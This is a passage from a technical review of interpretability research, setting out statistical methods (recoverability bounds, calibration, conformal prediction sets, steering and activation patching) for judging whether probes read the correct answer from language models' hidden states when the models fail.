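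In the guessing population the bound would be very close to the true 20%. In the uniform population it would be about 42% if wrong readings were spread evenly over the other seven obligations, although every failure is somewhat readable and none is legible. To bound the share with a recoverability of at least one half, we can use the ten readings of the original query directly. A failure below one half gets nine or more correct readings with probability at most 0.011. If a share $F$ of the failures does that well, the share $s$ at or above one half satisfies

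$$s \ge \frac{F - 0.011}{1 - 0.011}$$

apart from sampling error in $F$. This gives 19% for the guessing population and zero for the uniform one.

The 20 readings of a failure have to be independent, so the researcher should combine any probes that share training trials into one reading by majority vote, much as Zhong and colleagues combined finetuning runs. The bound then applies to the recoverability of the vote. The bound holds on average even if different failures aren't independent of each other, but the researcher still has to resample whole probes to get a confidence interval.

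### The population as a prior

If we knew how recoverability varied across the failures, we could calculate how likely a particular failure is to be legible. In the guessing population, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a failure is readable after $m$ correct readings out of $m$:

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8 \times (1/8)^m}$$

This probability is 2/3 after one correct reading, 94% after two and 99% after three. The remainder (1/3, 6% and 1%) is the local false discovery rate, the probability that a case is null given its own result.

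In the all-or-nothing population, one correct reading proves that a failure is legible. In the uniform population, no number of correct readings shows that one failure is more legible than the others, because the next probe has a 0.30 chance of being right on each of them. This would hold even after ten correct readings in a row on one failure, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

The posterior probability therefore depends heavily on a population that the researcher has to estimate. With two readings per failure, the guessing population and the earlier alternative (52.5% of failures at 0, 35% at about one half and 12.5% at 1) fit the data equally well. Under the alternative, a failure with two correct readings has a 59% chance of belonging to the top group and a 41% chance of belonging to the middle group. Its probability of being legible is therefore 100% if the middle group just reaches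 the threshold and 59% if that group falls just short, compared with 94% under the guessing population.

*A frequentist local false discovery rate* (2025) notes that if the truth of each hypothesis is fixed, the probability that any one of them is true is always 0 or 1. If a failure's recoverability is also fixed, the 94% is better understood as a statement about a group, meaning that about 94% of the failures with two correct readings out of two are legible. This is Dawid's reference-class problem again, with the record of readings defining the class.

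### Swapping the query within one list

Retraining takes thousands of new trials, but swapping the query takes only eight runs of the model per list. The researcher counts how many of the eight queries one probe decodes correctly. A probe that ignores the query gets one right, and a probe that guesses independently each time gets six or more right with probability 0.00009, so six out of eight meets the Bonferroni cutoff for 100 lists. Hidden states for the same list resemble each other, however, so the eight readings may not be independent and the p-value is only a rough guide. One probe can therefore provide strong evidence about a single list, but not about a single query.

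If the model fails on only one of the eight queries, a probe that copies the model's output scores seven out of eight but is wrong about that failure.

We can check how far this objection goes in the binding experiment by comparing each probe's average score over swapped queries with the model's task accuracy. If the probe were right only where the model is right, its swap score couldn't exceed the task accuracy. Any excess has to come from failures, and dividing it by the failure rate gives the lowest possible probe accuracy on failed queries. (This assumes that the model answers swapped queries as accurately as those in the test fold.)

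| Model | Task accuracy | Swap score | Lowest possible accuracy on failed queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.979 | 0.978 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.571 | 0.515 | 0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.687 | 0.746 | 0.19 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.259 | 0.714 | 0.61 |

For seven of the sixteen models that Ravulapalli and colleagues tested, the swap score is no higher than the task accuracy, so correctly answered queries could account for the whole score. They clearly can't account for all of Pythia-1.4B's score.

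One remedy is to count only the queries that the model fails. Pythia-1.4B fails on about six of every eight. With six failed queries, a probe that ignores the query is right on at most one, and independent guesses have a 0.00016 probability of being right on five or more. OLMo-2-7B fails on only two or three of every eight, and even reading all three correctly gives a p-value of 0.002, which is too weak when 100 lists are tested.

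The restricted count still describes the list as a whole, and one of the five correct readings might be luck. To identify a single failure as legible, the researcher has to combine the swap with retraining and run many independent probes on all eight queries.

### Error control in recent interpretability research

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to identify individual legible failures with error control of this kind. Studies more often report average accuracy over a few seeds. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of how models represent syntax, gives the mean and standard deviation of probe accuracy over three seeds. For Llama-3.2-1B Instruct, accuracy was 0.625 on every seed, so the standard deviation was zero, but the three probes may still have been right on different examples.

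Researchers who do correct for multiple tests have mostly tested parts of a network or general patterns of behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows why the correction is needed, using a BERT model with random weights, which can't have learned anything about sentiment. Without a correction, several directions in its hidden states still correlate "significantly" with whether film reviews are positive or negative. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) controls the false discovery rate for features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's hidden states into simpler components. It concludes that only about 25% of the highly active features in one layer carry information relevant to the task.

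Madras and colleagues test claims about how a model generally behaves, such as how often its summaries exceed 100 words. Existing methods that use language models to find such patterns had false discovery rates of 40% to 95%. Adding eBH lowered the rates to around the 10% target, but the methods then found 36% fewer true patterns on average. The researchers distinguish patterns of failure from individual failures, and their procedure tests only the patterns.

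The closest existing tool is probably the method in *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* (2025), which selects individual cases. In one experiment, it picks high-quality answers from a stream of LLaMA-2-13B-chat's responses while controlling the false discovery rate. It uses confidence and uncertainty scores instead of a probe of the hidden state, and it selects good answers rather than legible failures. Adapting it to legibility would require a calibration set of failures that researchers had already classified as legible or not, for instance by retraining probes many times.

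## Confidence scores and the single failure

Showing that one failure is legible takes many probes that read the same hidden state. Someone using a model has only one probe and one reading. But the probe also assigns a probability to its answer, and a reading at 0.95 looks much more trustworthy than one at 0.30. If those probabilities were accurate, one reading might be enough.

A probe is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, it should be right on 90% of the trials where it assigns its answer a probability of 0.9. To check this, researchers sort trials into bins by probability and compare each bin's average probability with its share of correct answers. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of trials in each bin.

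Each bin mixes the model's successes with its failures. In an invented example, a probe gives its answer a probability of 0.9 on each of 100 trials, and the model is right on 80 of them. If the probe is right on 78 of the 80 successes and 12 of the 20 failures, it is right on 90 trials in total and perfectly calibrated, but its accuracy on the failures is only 0.6. By the bound used earlier for the arithmetic probes, calibration at this probability guarantees an accuracy of at least 0.5 on the failures when they make up a fifth of the trials. When they make up a tenth, a calibrated probe could be wrong on all of them.

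The gap is probably in this direction for the binding probes, which are more accurate on the model's successes than on its failures. A researcher could rescale the probabilities on known failures until they match the probes' accuracy on those failures. But the rescaled probabilities apply only to failures, and the user doesn't know whether a new trial is one.

### A calibrated probe that misses most errors

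We could instead train a probe to predict whether the model's answer is right, without naming the right answer. Calibration guarantees even less about failures for such a probe. If a model is right on 83% of trials, a probe that outputs 0.83 every time is perfectly calibrated but never rates an answer as more likely wrong than right.

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, examined which errors a real probe of this kind misses. They gave 35,854 hard maths problems to two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, that write out their reasoning before answering. This produced 144,000 reasoning traces per model, of which 20% (4B) and 17% (8B) ended in a wrong answer. They then sorted the wrong traces by letting the model try again from various points:

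1. Cut the trace into steps of at least 400 tokens.
2. Let the model continue eight times from the bare problem, from the end of steps 1 and 2, and from the end of every second step after that (sixteen times at some points). Record the share $V_t$ of continuations from step $t$ that reach the correct answer.
3. At each step, take the best share at that step or any later one, $V_t^* = \max_{t' \ge t} V_{t'}$.
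4. Find the first step at which $V_t^* \le 0.1$. With eight continuations, this means that none succeeded from there on.

A wrong trace is a capability gap if $V_t^*$ is already at or below 0.1 for the bare problem. It is a near miss if $V_t^*$ never falls that low, because another attempt could still have succeeded from any point tested. If $V_t^*$ starts above 0.1 and later falls to 0.1 or below, the trace is lost at one step, for example when the model makes a sign error and then builds on it. Among the 8B model's wrong traces, about 53% are capability gaps, 38% are lost at one step and 9% are near misses.

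The main probe is a small transformer that reads hidden states from two adjacent layers at each step. Subhnil and colleagues trained it only on whether the final answer was right. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct trace gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. The probe reached 0.81 for both the 4B and 8B models. A classifier that used only features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 and 0.77, respectively. The probe's advantage is clearly above zero but smaller than the 0.05 margin the researchers had set in advance for crediting the hidden states.

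The probe was well calibrated overall, with an expected calibration error of 0.014 (4B) and 0.024 (8B). But it still gave most wrong traces at least an even chance of being right:

| Type of wrong trace | Missed at 4B | Missed at 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 72% | 80% |
| Lost at one step | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 49% | 47% |

Weighted by how common each type is, this comes to about 78% of the 8B model's errors. This is consistent with the calibration result because fewer than a fifth of all traces are wrong.

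The probe also misses lost traces more often than it does near misses. After adjustment for problem difficulty, trace length, the position of the answer and the success rate from the bare problem, the difference is 12.5 percentage points at 8B but only 3.7 at 4B, below the 8-point minimum the researchers had set for an effect. One plausible reason is that a model that has settled on a wrong answer looks much like one that has settled on a right answer.

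A second probe, applied to the same hidden states, reverses the order. At 8B, the first probe scores a random lost trace above a random near miss with probability 0.76, while the second does so with probability 0.40. Subhnil and colleagues trained the second probe on the success rates of continuations from wrong traces. By definition, those rates are higher at the end of a near miss than at the end of a lost trace, so the probe learned to rank near misses higher. The probes also differ in attention pattern, step weighting and training schedule, so the labels may not fully explain the reversal. Someone comparing two wrong traces by their scores could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which probe they used.

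The researchers also used probes to find the step at which the model lost the trace. At 4B, a probe came within two steps on 46.3% of lost traces, while a rule that used only the trace's length did so on 46.9%. This is weak evidence that the hidden states lack the information. The labels are noisy. In a separate round with half as many continuations at each point, the researchers labelled 815 of the same traces as lost, but they had given 84 of these a different type in the main round. For about half of all traces, they had also read the final step's hidden state from a position in an earlier step.

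### Resampling an answer and reading it

Subhnil and colleagues call a trace recoverable if the model can still reach the correct answer by continuing from it. Here, recoverability instead means the chance that a newly trained probe would read the correct answer from the hidden state. When the model continues from a near miss, it reasons further, often for thousands of tokens, so the answer it reaches may not have been present in the original hidden state.

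A probe can also read the correct answer when the model would rarely produce it if sampled again. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's test of Pythia-1.4B, the model gave the correct obligation a probability below 1/6 on about two-thirds of the failures that the probe read correctly.

A correctness probe measures neither property directly. A low score on a wrong trace means the hidden state contains signs of an error, such as an unusual problem or an unsettled calculation. Those signs may not identify the correct answer unless only two answers are possible.

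### Disagreement between probe and output

In the binding experiment, the probe does name an answer, so we can compare it with the model's. Ravulapalli and colleagues score each trial by

$$c = \mathrm{conf}_{\text{probe}} \cdot \big(2\,\mathbf{1}[\text{probe} = \text{output}] - 1\big)$$

where the indicator is 1 if the probe and the model name the same obligation and 0 otherwise. A probe with a confidence of 0.9 gives a score of +0.9 if it agrees with the output and −0.9 if it disagrees. The sign is needed because the probe is often right, and confident, on trials the model gets wrong. Its confidence alone therefore doesn't indicate whether the output is right.

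They tested how well this signed disagreement score separates correct outputs from wrong ones across all 200 test trials, for all sixteen models:

| Comparison | Change in AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Signed score against the model's confidence | +0.079 | +0.036 to +0.126 |
| Signed score against self-consistency | +0.065 | +0.016 to +0.117 |
| Signed score against predictive entropy | +0.025 | −0.025 to +0.078 |
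| Raw probe confidence against the model's confidence | +0.003 | −0.017 to +0.024 |

The model's confidence is the gap between its two highest logits. Self-consistency is the most common answer's share of 16 random draws from the model's probabilities, and predictive entropy measures how widely those probabilities are spread. Entropy is the most important comparison in practice, because anyone can calculate it from the output without training a probe. The signed score beats entropy on only nine of the sixteen models, and the average gain could be zero. The four largest gains are on OPT-1.3B, Pythia-2.8B, Pythia-1.4B and OLMo-2-7B, the four models on which the probe reads more than half of the failures.

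The probe's advantage over the model's own confidence also persisted after some changes to the task. On six models, a probe fitted once still outperformed confidence by 0.100 on average when the researchers changed the words, the distractor prose or the amount of distractor text. When they made two of these changes at once, the probe did worse than confidence on one model, OLMoE-1B-7B.

A disagreement does not establish that the probe is right. At most one of the two answers is correct, and both may be wrong. We can estimate how often each happens if the swap scores are again a fair estimate of the probe's accuracy over all trials. On OLMo-2-7B, a test fold of 200 would have about 21 trials on which only the model is right and 33 on which only the probe is. On another 30 both are wrong, but we don't know how many of those count as disagreements, because the probe and the model may name the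 same wrong word. This gives a range for each model:

| Model | Output wrong, all trials | Output wrong when they disagree | Probe right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 74% | 96–98% | 62–96% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 31% | 61–75% | 39–61% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 73% | 38–82% | 11–38% |

On OLMo-2-7B, a disagreement roughly doubles the chance that the output is wrong, but the probe's alternative may well be wrong too. Ravulapalli and colleagues chose not to call their score a "certificate" because the word would imply a formal guarantee that the score doesn't have.

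### From a ranking to a verdict

AUROC measures only whether a score puts trials in the right order. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a trivia question correctly before it produced any of the answer. They report AUROC without converting the scores to probabilities, and point out that any rescaling that keeps the order leaves AUROC unchanged. A score that gave 0.90 to every wrong answer and 0.91 to every right one would have a perfect AUROC of 1, although someone who saw either number alone would think the answer was probably right.

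To judge a single trace, we need a cutoff, and the share of flagged traces that are wrong depends on how common failures are. Suppose the scores of right and wrong traces follow two bell curves of equal width with an AUROC of 0.81, and 17% of traces are wrong, as for the 8B model. A cutoff that catches 80% of the wrong traces also flags about 34% of the right ones. Since right traces are much more common, about two-thirds of the flagged traces are right.

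A probe's scores can also rank trials well overall but poorly within the group we care about. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted a wrong intermediate result in chains of arithmetic problems. Linear probes separated corrupted chains from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model settings. Some models still reached the right final answer on some corrupted chains, and the same probes were near chance at predicting which corrupted chains would end wrong. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found a similar limit across subjects. Their probes, trained on trivia, also worked on questions about cities and notable people, but did little better than chance on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems.

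### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction provides a formal guarantee from a single pass, at the price of naming several answers instead of one. For a probe and a target of 90%, it works as follows:

1. Set aside $n$ calibration trials with known answers.
2. On each one, calculate 1 minus the probability that the probe gave the correct answer. A high value means that the correct answer looked unlikely.
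3. Sort these values and take the one at position $\lceil 0.9(n+1) \rceil$. With 200 calibration trials, this is the 181st smallest.
4. On a new trial, list every answer whose value is no higher.

If the 181st value is 0.95, the set contains every obligation to which the probe gives a probability of at least 0.05. Provided that the new trial comes from the same source as the calibration trials, the set has at least a 90% probability of containing the correct answer. This holds even for a poor probe, though its sets are larger.

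The sets' 90% coverage is an average over all trials, so when a set contains a single answer that differs from the model's output, that answer does not necessarily have a 90% chance of being right. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but might be right for none of those under 25. Similarly, if a model fails on 10% of trials, sets that always contain the correct answer when the model succeeds and never when it fails have exactly 90% coverage.

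A stricter coverage target helps, but only when failures are common enough. If a share $\varphi$ of trials are failures and the sets miss the correct answer on at most a share $\alpha$ of all trials, they miss it on at most $\alpha/\varphi$ of the failures. On OLMo-2-7B, where 31% of trials are failures, 90% coverage overall guarantees 68% coverage of the failures. On Qwen2.5-14B, where 2% of trials are failures, it guarantees no coverage of them, and guaranteeing 90% would require about 99.8% coverage overall. The probe would usually have to list many words to reach that.

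### Coverage at every input

Ideally, the guarantee would hold for each hidden state separately. Barber and colleagues recount a proof by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman that no useful method can provide this from a finite number of examples if the guarantee must hold for any data distribution and no single input has a positive probability of appearing again.

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives the version for a fixed list of possible answers. With a 90% guarantee at every input, each answer, right or wrong, must be in the set with probability at least 0.9. For a pool of 25 obligations, the average set would contain at least 22.5 of them. The calibration data almost never include the exact input in question, so the correct answer could change abruptly there without any sign in the data. A method whose guarantee must hold under every distribution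 therefore has to allow for every answer.

Hidden states fit the third condition well enough, because two prompts with different random distractors will almost never produce the same vector, even though a computer can store only finitely many. A researcher could relax the first condition by assuming that similar hidden states tend to have the same correct answer. Coverage at each input can then become approximately right as the data grow, but the user has to trust that the assumption holds on the trials where the model went wrong.

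Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker requirement, such as coverage within every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude way to get 90% coverage in every such group is to require 99% overall, because even if all the misses fell in one group, they would be at most a tenth of it. For numerical predictions, they prove that essentially no method gives narrower intervals on average than this crude approach if the guarantee has to hold for every distribution.

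Guarantees for a few groups chosen in advance are much easier to obtain. For the binding task, a researcher could calibrate separately for each position in the list, because the user can see which position the query concerns. But the user can't tell whether a new trial is a success or a failure without knowing the correct answer.

Vovk's method partly avoids this because it allows groups that depend on the correct answer. We suppose each candidate answer in turn is correct. If the candidate differs from the model's output, the trial would be a failure, so we compare the candidate with the correct answers on the calibration failures. If it matches the output, we compare it with the calibration successes. We keep every candidate that doesn't fall among the worst tenth of its comparison group. The resulting sets contain the correct answer on at least 90% of failures, even if we don't know which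 new trials are failures.

This coverage guarantee is still an average over failures, and meeting it can require large sets. Qwen2.5-14B has about four failures in a fold of 200, and the method needs at least nine calibration failures to exclude any word other than the model's own output. OLMo-2-7B has enough failures, but the probe's first choice is right on only 52% of them, so sets with 90% coverage often need several alternatives. The sets also have to include the model's own output on at least 90% of successes. A user would typically see the output alongside other words, with no indication of which is correct.

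Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, target the cases that matter most here, in which a classifier is confident and wrong. They adjust coverage using two quantities available for every new case: the classifier's confidence and an estimate of how far it departs from the best possible classifier. On several image datasets, this generally made coverage more even across groups. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) suggests testing for uneven coverage directly by training a second classifier to predict from the input whether the set will contain the correct answer. If the second classifier predicts better than a constant 90%, coverage is uneven.

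### One flagged answer

Suppose that OLMo-2-7B names one obligation and the probe names another with a probability of 0.9. The user doesn't know whether the model is wrong, but can see the disagreement. If earlier trials from the same source have known answers, the user can look up those with similar scores and count how often the output was wrong and how often the probe was right. The user might find that about 70% of such outputs were wrong and that the probe's alternative was right about half the time. Both rates describe a group of trials that the user can identify in advance, so they avoid the main problem with calibration on failures. They may not hold if the new trial comes from a different source.

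Neither number shows that this particular answer is a legible failure. To be one, the answer has to be wrong, and newly trained probes have to output the correct answer at least half the time. The user could save the hidden state and train twenty more probes. If nineteen output the same word, and their output changed when the query changed, the reading would be stable and specific to the query.

Recoverability counts readings of the *correct* answer, so a user who doesn't know that answer can't compute it. Probes can also read the same wrong answer every time, for instance when the hidden state resembles one produced by a query about a different entity. Without checking the answer against the prompt or another source, the user can claim only that probes consistently read this word from the hidden state, and that readings this consistent were right in a certain share of earlier trials.

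## Repairing individual errors by intervention

Even if twenty probes all read the correct word from a hidden state, the model's later layers may not use the information the probes picked up. Researchers test this by changing the hidden state partway through a run, letting the remaining layers continue, and checking whether the answer changes. If a wrong answer becomes right, they have repaired the trial. A repair can be observed on a single trial, but it doesn't prove that the error was legible, because an intervention can put an answer into a hidden state that didn't contain it.

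### Steering toward the probe's answer

Ravulapalli and colleagues ran their repair experiment on eight models, with six pairs per prompt and 256 distractor tokens that resemble code. Each model got 1,200 trials in three folds of 400. They scored answers over the six listed obligations only, so chance is 1/6. The intervention works as follows:

1. On the training fold, average the hidden states of all trials with the same correct obligation $c$. Call this average $\mu_c$.
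2. Choose the layer where the probe is most accurate on the failures in the validation fold.
3. On a test trial, note the obligation $e$ that the model outputs and the obligation $\hat{c}$ that the probe names.
4. Add to the hidden state $h$ at the last position a vector that points from $\mu_e$ toward $\mu_{\hat{c}}$ and is half as long as $h$:

$$h \leftarrow h + 0.5\,\|h\|\,\frac{\mu_{\hat{c}} - \mu_e}{\|\mu_{\hat{c}} - \mu_e\|}$$

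5. Run the remaining layers and record the new answer.

The researchers add nothing when the probe and the output agree, so they intervene only on trials that the signed disagreement score would flag. No step uses the test trial's correct answer.

Accuracy rose on all eight models, by 0.168 on average (95% interval 0.066 to 0.280). A random vector of the same length repaired only 2% to 18% of the failures, depending on the model. A push toward the correct obligation, which requires knowing the correct label, repaired 18% to 100%. This push could not spoil correct answers, because the vector is zero when the output is already right.

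The 18% is for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. Even a perfect probe could have repaired no more than that with this push, so a failed repair is weak evidence that an error is illegible. On the original eight-pair task, the researchers also wrote the probe's answer back into the prompt before the query, which raised DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's accuracy from 0.279 to 0.687. The size of the gain is puzzling because the probe followed only about a fifth of the swapped queries on this model. The researchers did not keep the per-trial records that might explain it.

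### Repaired and spoiled trials

A change in accuracy is the difference between two groups of trials. If $a$ is the accuracy before the push, $\rho$ the share of failures it repairs and $\kappa$ the share of correct answers it keeps, then

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,\rho - a\,(1-\kappa)$$

For Qwen2.5-1.5B, $a = 0.32$, $\rho = 0.31$ and $\kappa = 0.64$. The push therefore repaired about 21% of all trials and spoiled 11.5%, for a net gain of about 10 points. We can do the same calculation for the other models (small mismatches with the net change are due to rounding):

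| Model | Accuracy before | Repaired, % of all trials | Spoiled, % of all trials | Net change, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.323 | 45.4 | 2.3 | +43.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.323 | 44.0 | 6.8 | +37.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.487 | 32.3 | 5.4 | +27.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 18.6 | 7.6 | +11.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.320 | 21.1 | 11.5 | +9.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 0.247 | 7.5 | 3.5 | +4.0 |
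| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 0.887 | 4.3 | 2.7 | +2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.890 | 5.7 | 5.3 | +0.7 |

On Qwen2.5-14B, the push repaired about half of the model's 44 failures but spoiled nearly as many correct answers, for a net change of +0.7 points. Every spoiled trial began with a misreading by the probe, because any probe reading that differs from a correct output is wrong.

A stronger intervention can change more answers while its average effect shrinks. When the researchers made the vector four times as long, the net gain on DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B fell from 4.0 to 1.5 points, and the share of correct answers that stayed correct fell from 86% to 46%. By the formula above, the longer vector made a right answer wrong in about 13% of all trials and a wrong answer right in about 15%. Together, these changes were more than twice as frequent as with the original vector.

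Steering had shown this kind of variation before. The usual method adds the same vector, such as a direction for a certain attitude, on every input. Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that the size and sign of the effect varied from input to input. In many of their datasets, the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), this was partly because the models favoured particular answer tokens, such as "A" over "B", even though the data used to build the vectors were balanced.

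### Two pushes on the same trial

On Pythia-1.4B, the push toward the probe's answer repaired 67% of the failures and the random push repaired 8%. Some of the 67% might be trials where any disturbance of that size would have worked. The two rates limit how many there can be. Let $D$ be the event that the decoded push repairs a failure and $R$ the event that the random push does. Both can happen on at most 8% of the failures, so

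$$P(D \text{ and not } R) \ge 0.67 - 0.08 = 0.59$$

and as a share of the decoded push's repairs this is $0.59/0.67 \approx 0.88$. At least 88% of the repaired trials are therefore ones that this random push would not have repaired. In general the bound is $1 - P(R)/P(D)$. It ranges from 65% for Qwen2.5-14B to 95% for OLMo-2-7B.

Pythia-1.4B had 271 failures in the test fold, and several joint tables fit the two rates:

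| Repaired by | Largest possible overlap | Independent repairs | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pushes | 22 | 15 | 0 |
| Decoded push only | 160 | 167 | 182 |
| Random push only | 0 | 7 | 22 |
| Neither | 89 | 82 | 67 |

In a drug trial, researchers usually have to settle for bounds like this because each patient gets either the drug or the placebo. With a frozen model, a researcher can run the same prompt with no push, with the decoded push and with the random push, and see all three answers. In a separate reimplementation, runs with no push repaired no failures and spoiled no correct answers, so rerunning the model did not by itself change its answers. Ravulapalli and colleagues already applied both pushes to the same trials, so they could report the joint table instead of two separate rates, and list the trials in each cell.

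The 88% is also based on one random vector per trial. Another random vector might repair a different 8%, and someone who tried enough of them might find one that repairs a large share of the failures.

### Where the repaired answer comes from

A random vector is a weak baseline because it usually doesn't point toward any of the listed obligations. A stricter baseline would push toward one of the five listed obligations that the model did not output, picked at random. One pick in five would be correct, making the push identical to the correct-label push, which repairs 94% of Pythia-1.4B's failures. Random picks would therefore repair about 19% of the failures without using any information from the hidden state.

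The decoded push did much better than that on Pythia-1.4B, repairing 67%. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, random picks would also repair about 19%, and the decoded push repaired 31%. The same bound as before guarantees only that random picks would have missed at least 39% of the decoded push's repairs.

Unless it happens by accident, a repair requires the probe to identify the right obligation and the model to respond to the push. When the probe is right, the decoded push and the correct-label push are identical, so the repair adds no evidence about what the hidden state contained beyond the probe's single reading. That reading may have been correct by chance. Retraining the probe on fresh trials would help to check this, but repeating the push would not.

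To check that their code worked, the researchers also intervened at the final block, adding the difference between the output weights of the right word and those of the wrong one. This repaired 99% to 100% of the failures on every model, but it doesn't show that the models had known all of those answers.

A repair also doesn't show that the model normally uses the information the probe reads. The push moves the hidden state by half that state's length, and later layers may respond to such a large change in a way that plays no part in an ordinary run. Ravulapalli and colleagues say that their account of why the push works is incomplete. They found that the output is no less sensitive to the binding direction on failed trials than on successful ones. This rules out the explanation that the model fails because its output stage is insensitive to the binding, but it doesn't show what does cause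 the failures.

### Searching for a patch that works

The binding experiment tests one planned intervention per trial. Other studies test many interventions on each example and count the example as recovered if any of them works.

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, gave GSM8K problems to LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with two prompts, one asking for step-by-step reasoning (a chain of thought) and the other for the answer alone. They then patched the answer-only run. At one layer, they replaced the hidden state at the end of the prompt with that of one token from the chain, and let the model continue. They repeated this for every token in the chain at about half of the layers.

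Without a patch, the direct prompt gave the right answer on 8.7% of the problems for LLaMA and 19.8% for Qwen. At least one patch gave the right answer on 99.5% of the problems for LLaMA and 99.7% for Qwen. LLaMA's chain ended in a wrong answer on 211 problems, and at least one patch recovered the right answer on all but six of them.

"At least one patch" is a very lenient standard. If someone tries 50 independent patches and each has a 5% chance of producing the right answer by luck, the probability of at least one success is

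$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$$

LLaMA's chains average about 170 tokens, so the search covers roughly 2,800 patches per problem. If those patches were independent and each had a 0.2% chance of succeeding by luck, the search would find a success on 99.6% of the problems. Patches for the same problem resemble each other, so they amount to far fewer than 2,800 independent tries, but we don't know how many.

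Mehrafarin and colleagues tested whether successful patches had worked by luck. They took the roughly 65,000 patches that had succeeded on 100 problems for LLaMA and replaced each patched state with a random vector of the same length. The model still gave the right answer in 20.7% of cases, and in 67% when the replacement had a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the original state. The content of the state therefore matters for most of the successful patches.

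The implications for a single problem are less clear. Random vectors succeeded more than 13,000 times in this control, or about 135 times per problem on average. The control is reassuring if those successes are concentrated on a few easy problems, but if they are spread out, nearly every problem also has a random vector that "recovers" its answer. The researchers excluded patches that had failed, since noise might turn some of them into successes by chance. But a search over all patches also benefits from such chance successes, so a control for the 99.5% should include them. That means running the same search with random vectors and reporting the share of problems with at least one success.

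The paper also has figures that depend less on the search. On the median failed chain, 8.1% of LLaMA's patches succeeded, which could be compared with the success rate of random vectors on the same problem. The researchers also looked for a single location (a layer and a relative position in the chain) that works for many problems. The best one recovered 71% or 80% of the problems, depending on how long the model could continue. They chose it using these same problems, but choosing one location for the whole set leaves much less room for luck than choosing a new one for each problem.

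A patch that works reliably may still not contain the answer. The best location for patches was in the first quarter of the chain, and the model needed room to write a long continuation after them. When a patch led LLaMA to write out a full solution, the answer was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% when the patch led it to state only an answer. An early hidden state may do little more than switch the model back to step-by-step reasoning, and the model then solves the problem from the beginning.

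### Predicting which patch will work

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, by Mehrafarin and Konstas, extends the patching to 25 tasks and uses linear probes to predict whether patching a given state will work. On average, patching worked for 17% of LLaMA's states and 28% of Qwen's. On new questions, the probes reached a mean AUROC of 0.84 for LLaMA and 0.80 for Qwen. Control probes given only a state's position in the chain reached about 0.55 and 0.53.

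The probe makes its prediction for a single state before anyone tries the patch, so a long search can't inflate it. But the prediction is unreliable for any one state. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, and the cutoff is set to catch 80% of LLaMA's working states, only 36% of the states it flags would work. Patching in only the highest-scoring state from each chain might be better, since it would replace the search with one attempt. The study measures how well the probes rank states, but not how often that single attempt would succeed.

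Mehrafarin and Konstas also built a direction for each question by averaging its working states and subtracting half the average of its failing states. They then rotated the last hidden state of the direct prompt to point in that direction. This corrected 1,192 of the 1,867 questions (64%) that LLaMA had answered wrongly with both prompts, and 1,014 of 1,441 (70%) for Qwen.

These repairs required the correct answers to sort the states into working and failing ones. If different states push the model toward different answers more or less arbitrarily, averaging the states that happen to produce the correct answer could still give a direction that produces it, whether or not the model had worked it out.

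Some evidence supports this concern. When the researchers rotated the state toward the average of the failing states instead, LLaMA correctly answered only 7% of the true-or-false questions about Boolean expressions, where guessing would get half right. Some of those wrong answers may have been unreadable text, which the study also counts as wrong. A direct test would sort the states by whether they produce a particular *wrong* answer, build a direction from them in the same way and check how often using it produces that answer.

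The gains disappeared without a question's own labels. Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged the directions within each task and applied the average to every question in that task. Compared with the direct prompt, LLaMA's mean accuracy stayed at 46% and Qwen's fell from 52% to 50%. They also trained a regression model to predict the direction from the direct prompt, but this didn't improve accuracy either.

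### Errors that steering did not correct

Two other studies from 2026 report that steering mostly fails to correct errors that probes can detect.

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, asked seven models 500 trivia questions and trained probes to predict whether the answer would be wrong. They took the difference between the average hidden states for right and wrong answers, and added multiples of it to the state just before the answer. They tried three strengths in each direction, and steering corrected none of the errors in any of the 42 combinations of model and setting. They suggest that the difference may accompany errors without causing them, or that intervening at a single layer and position may be too crude.

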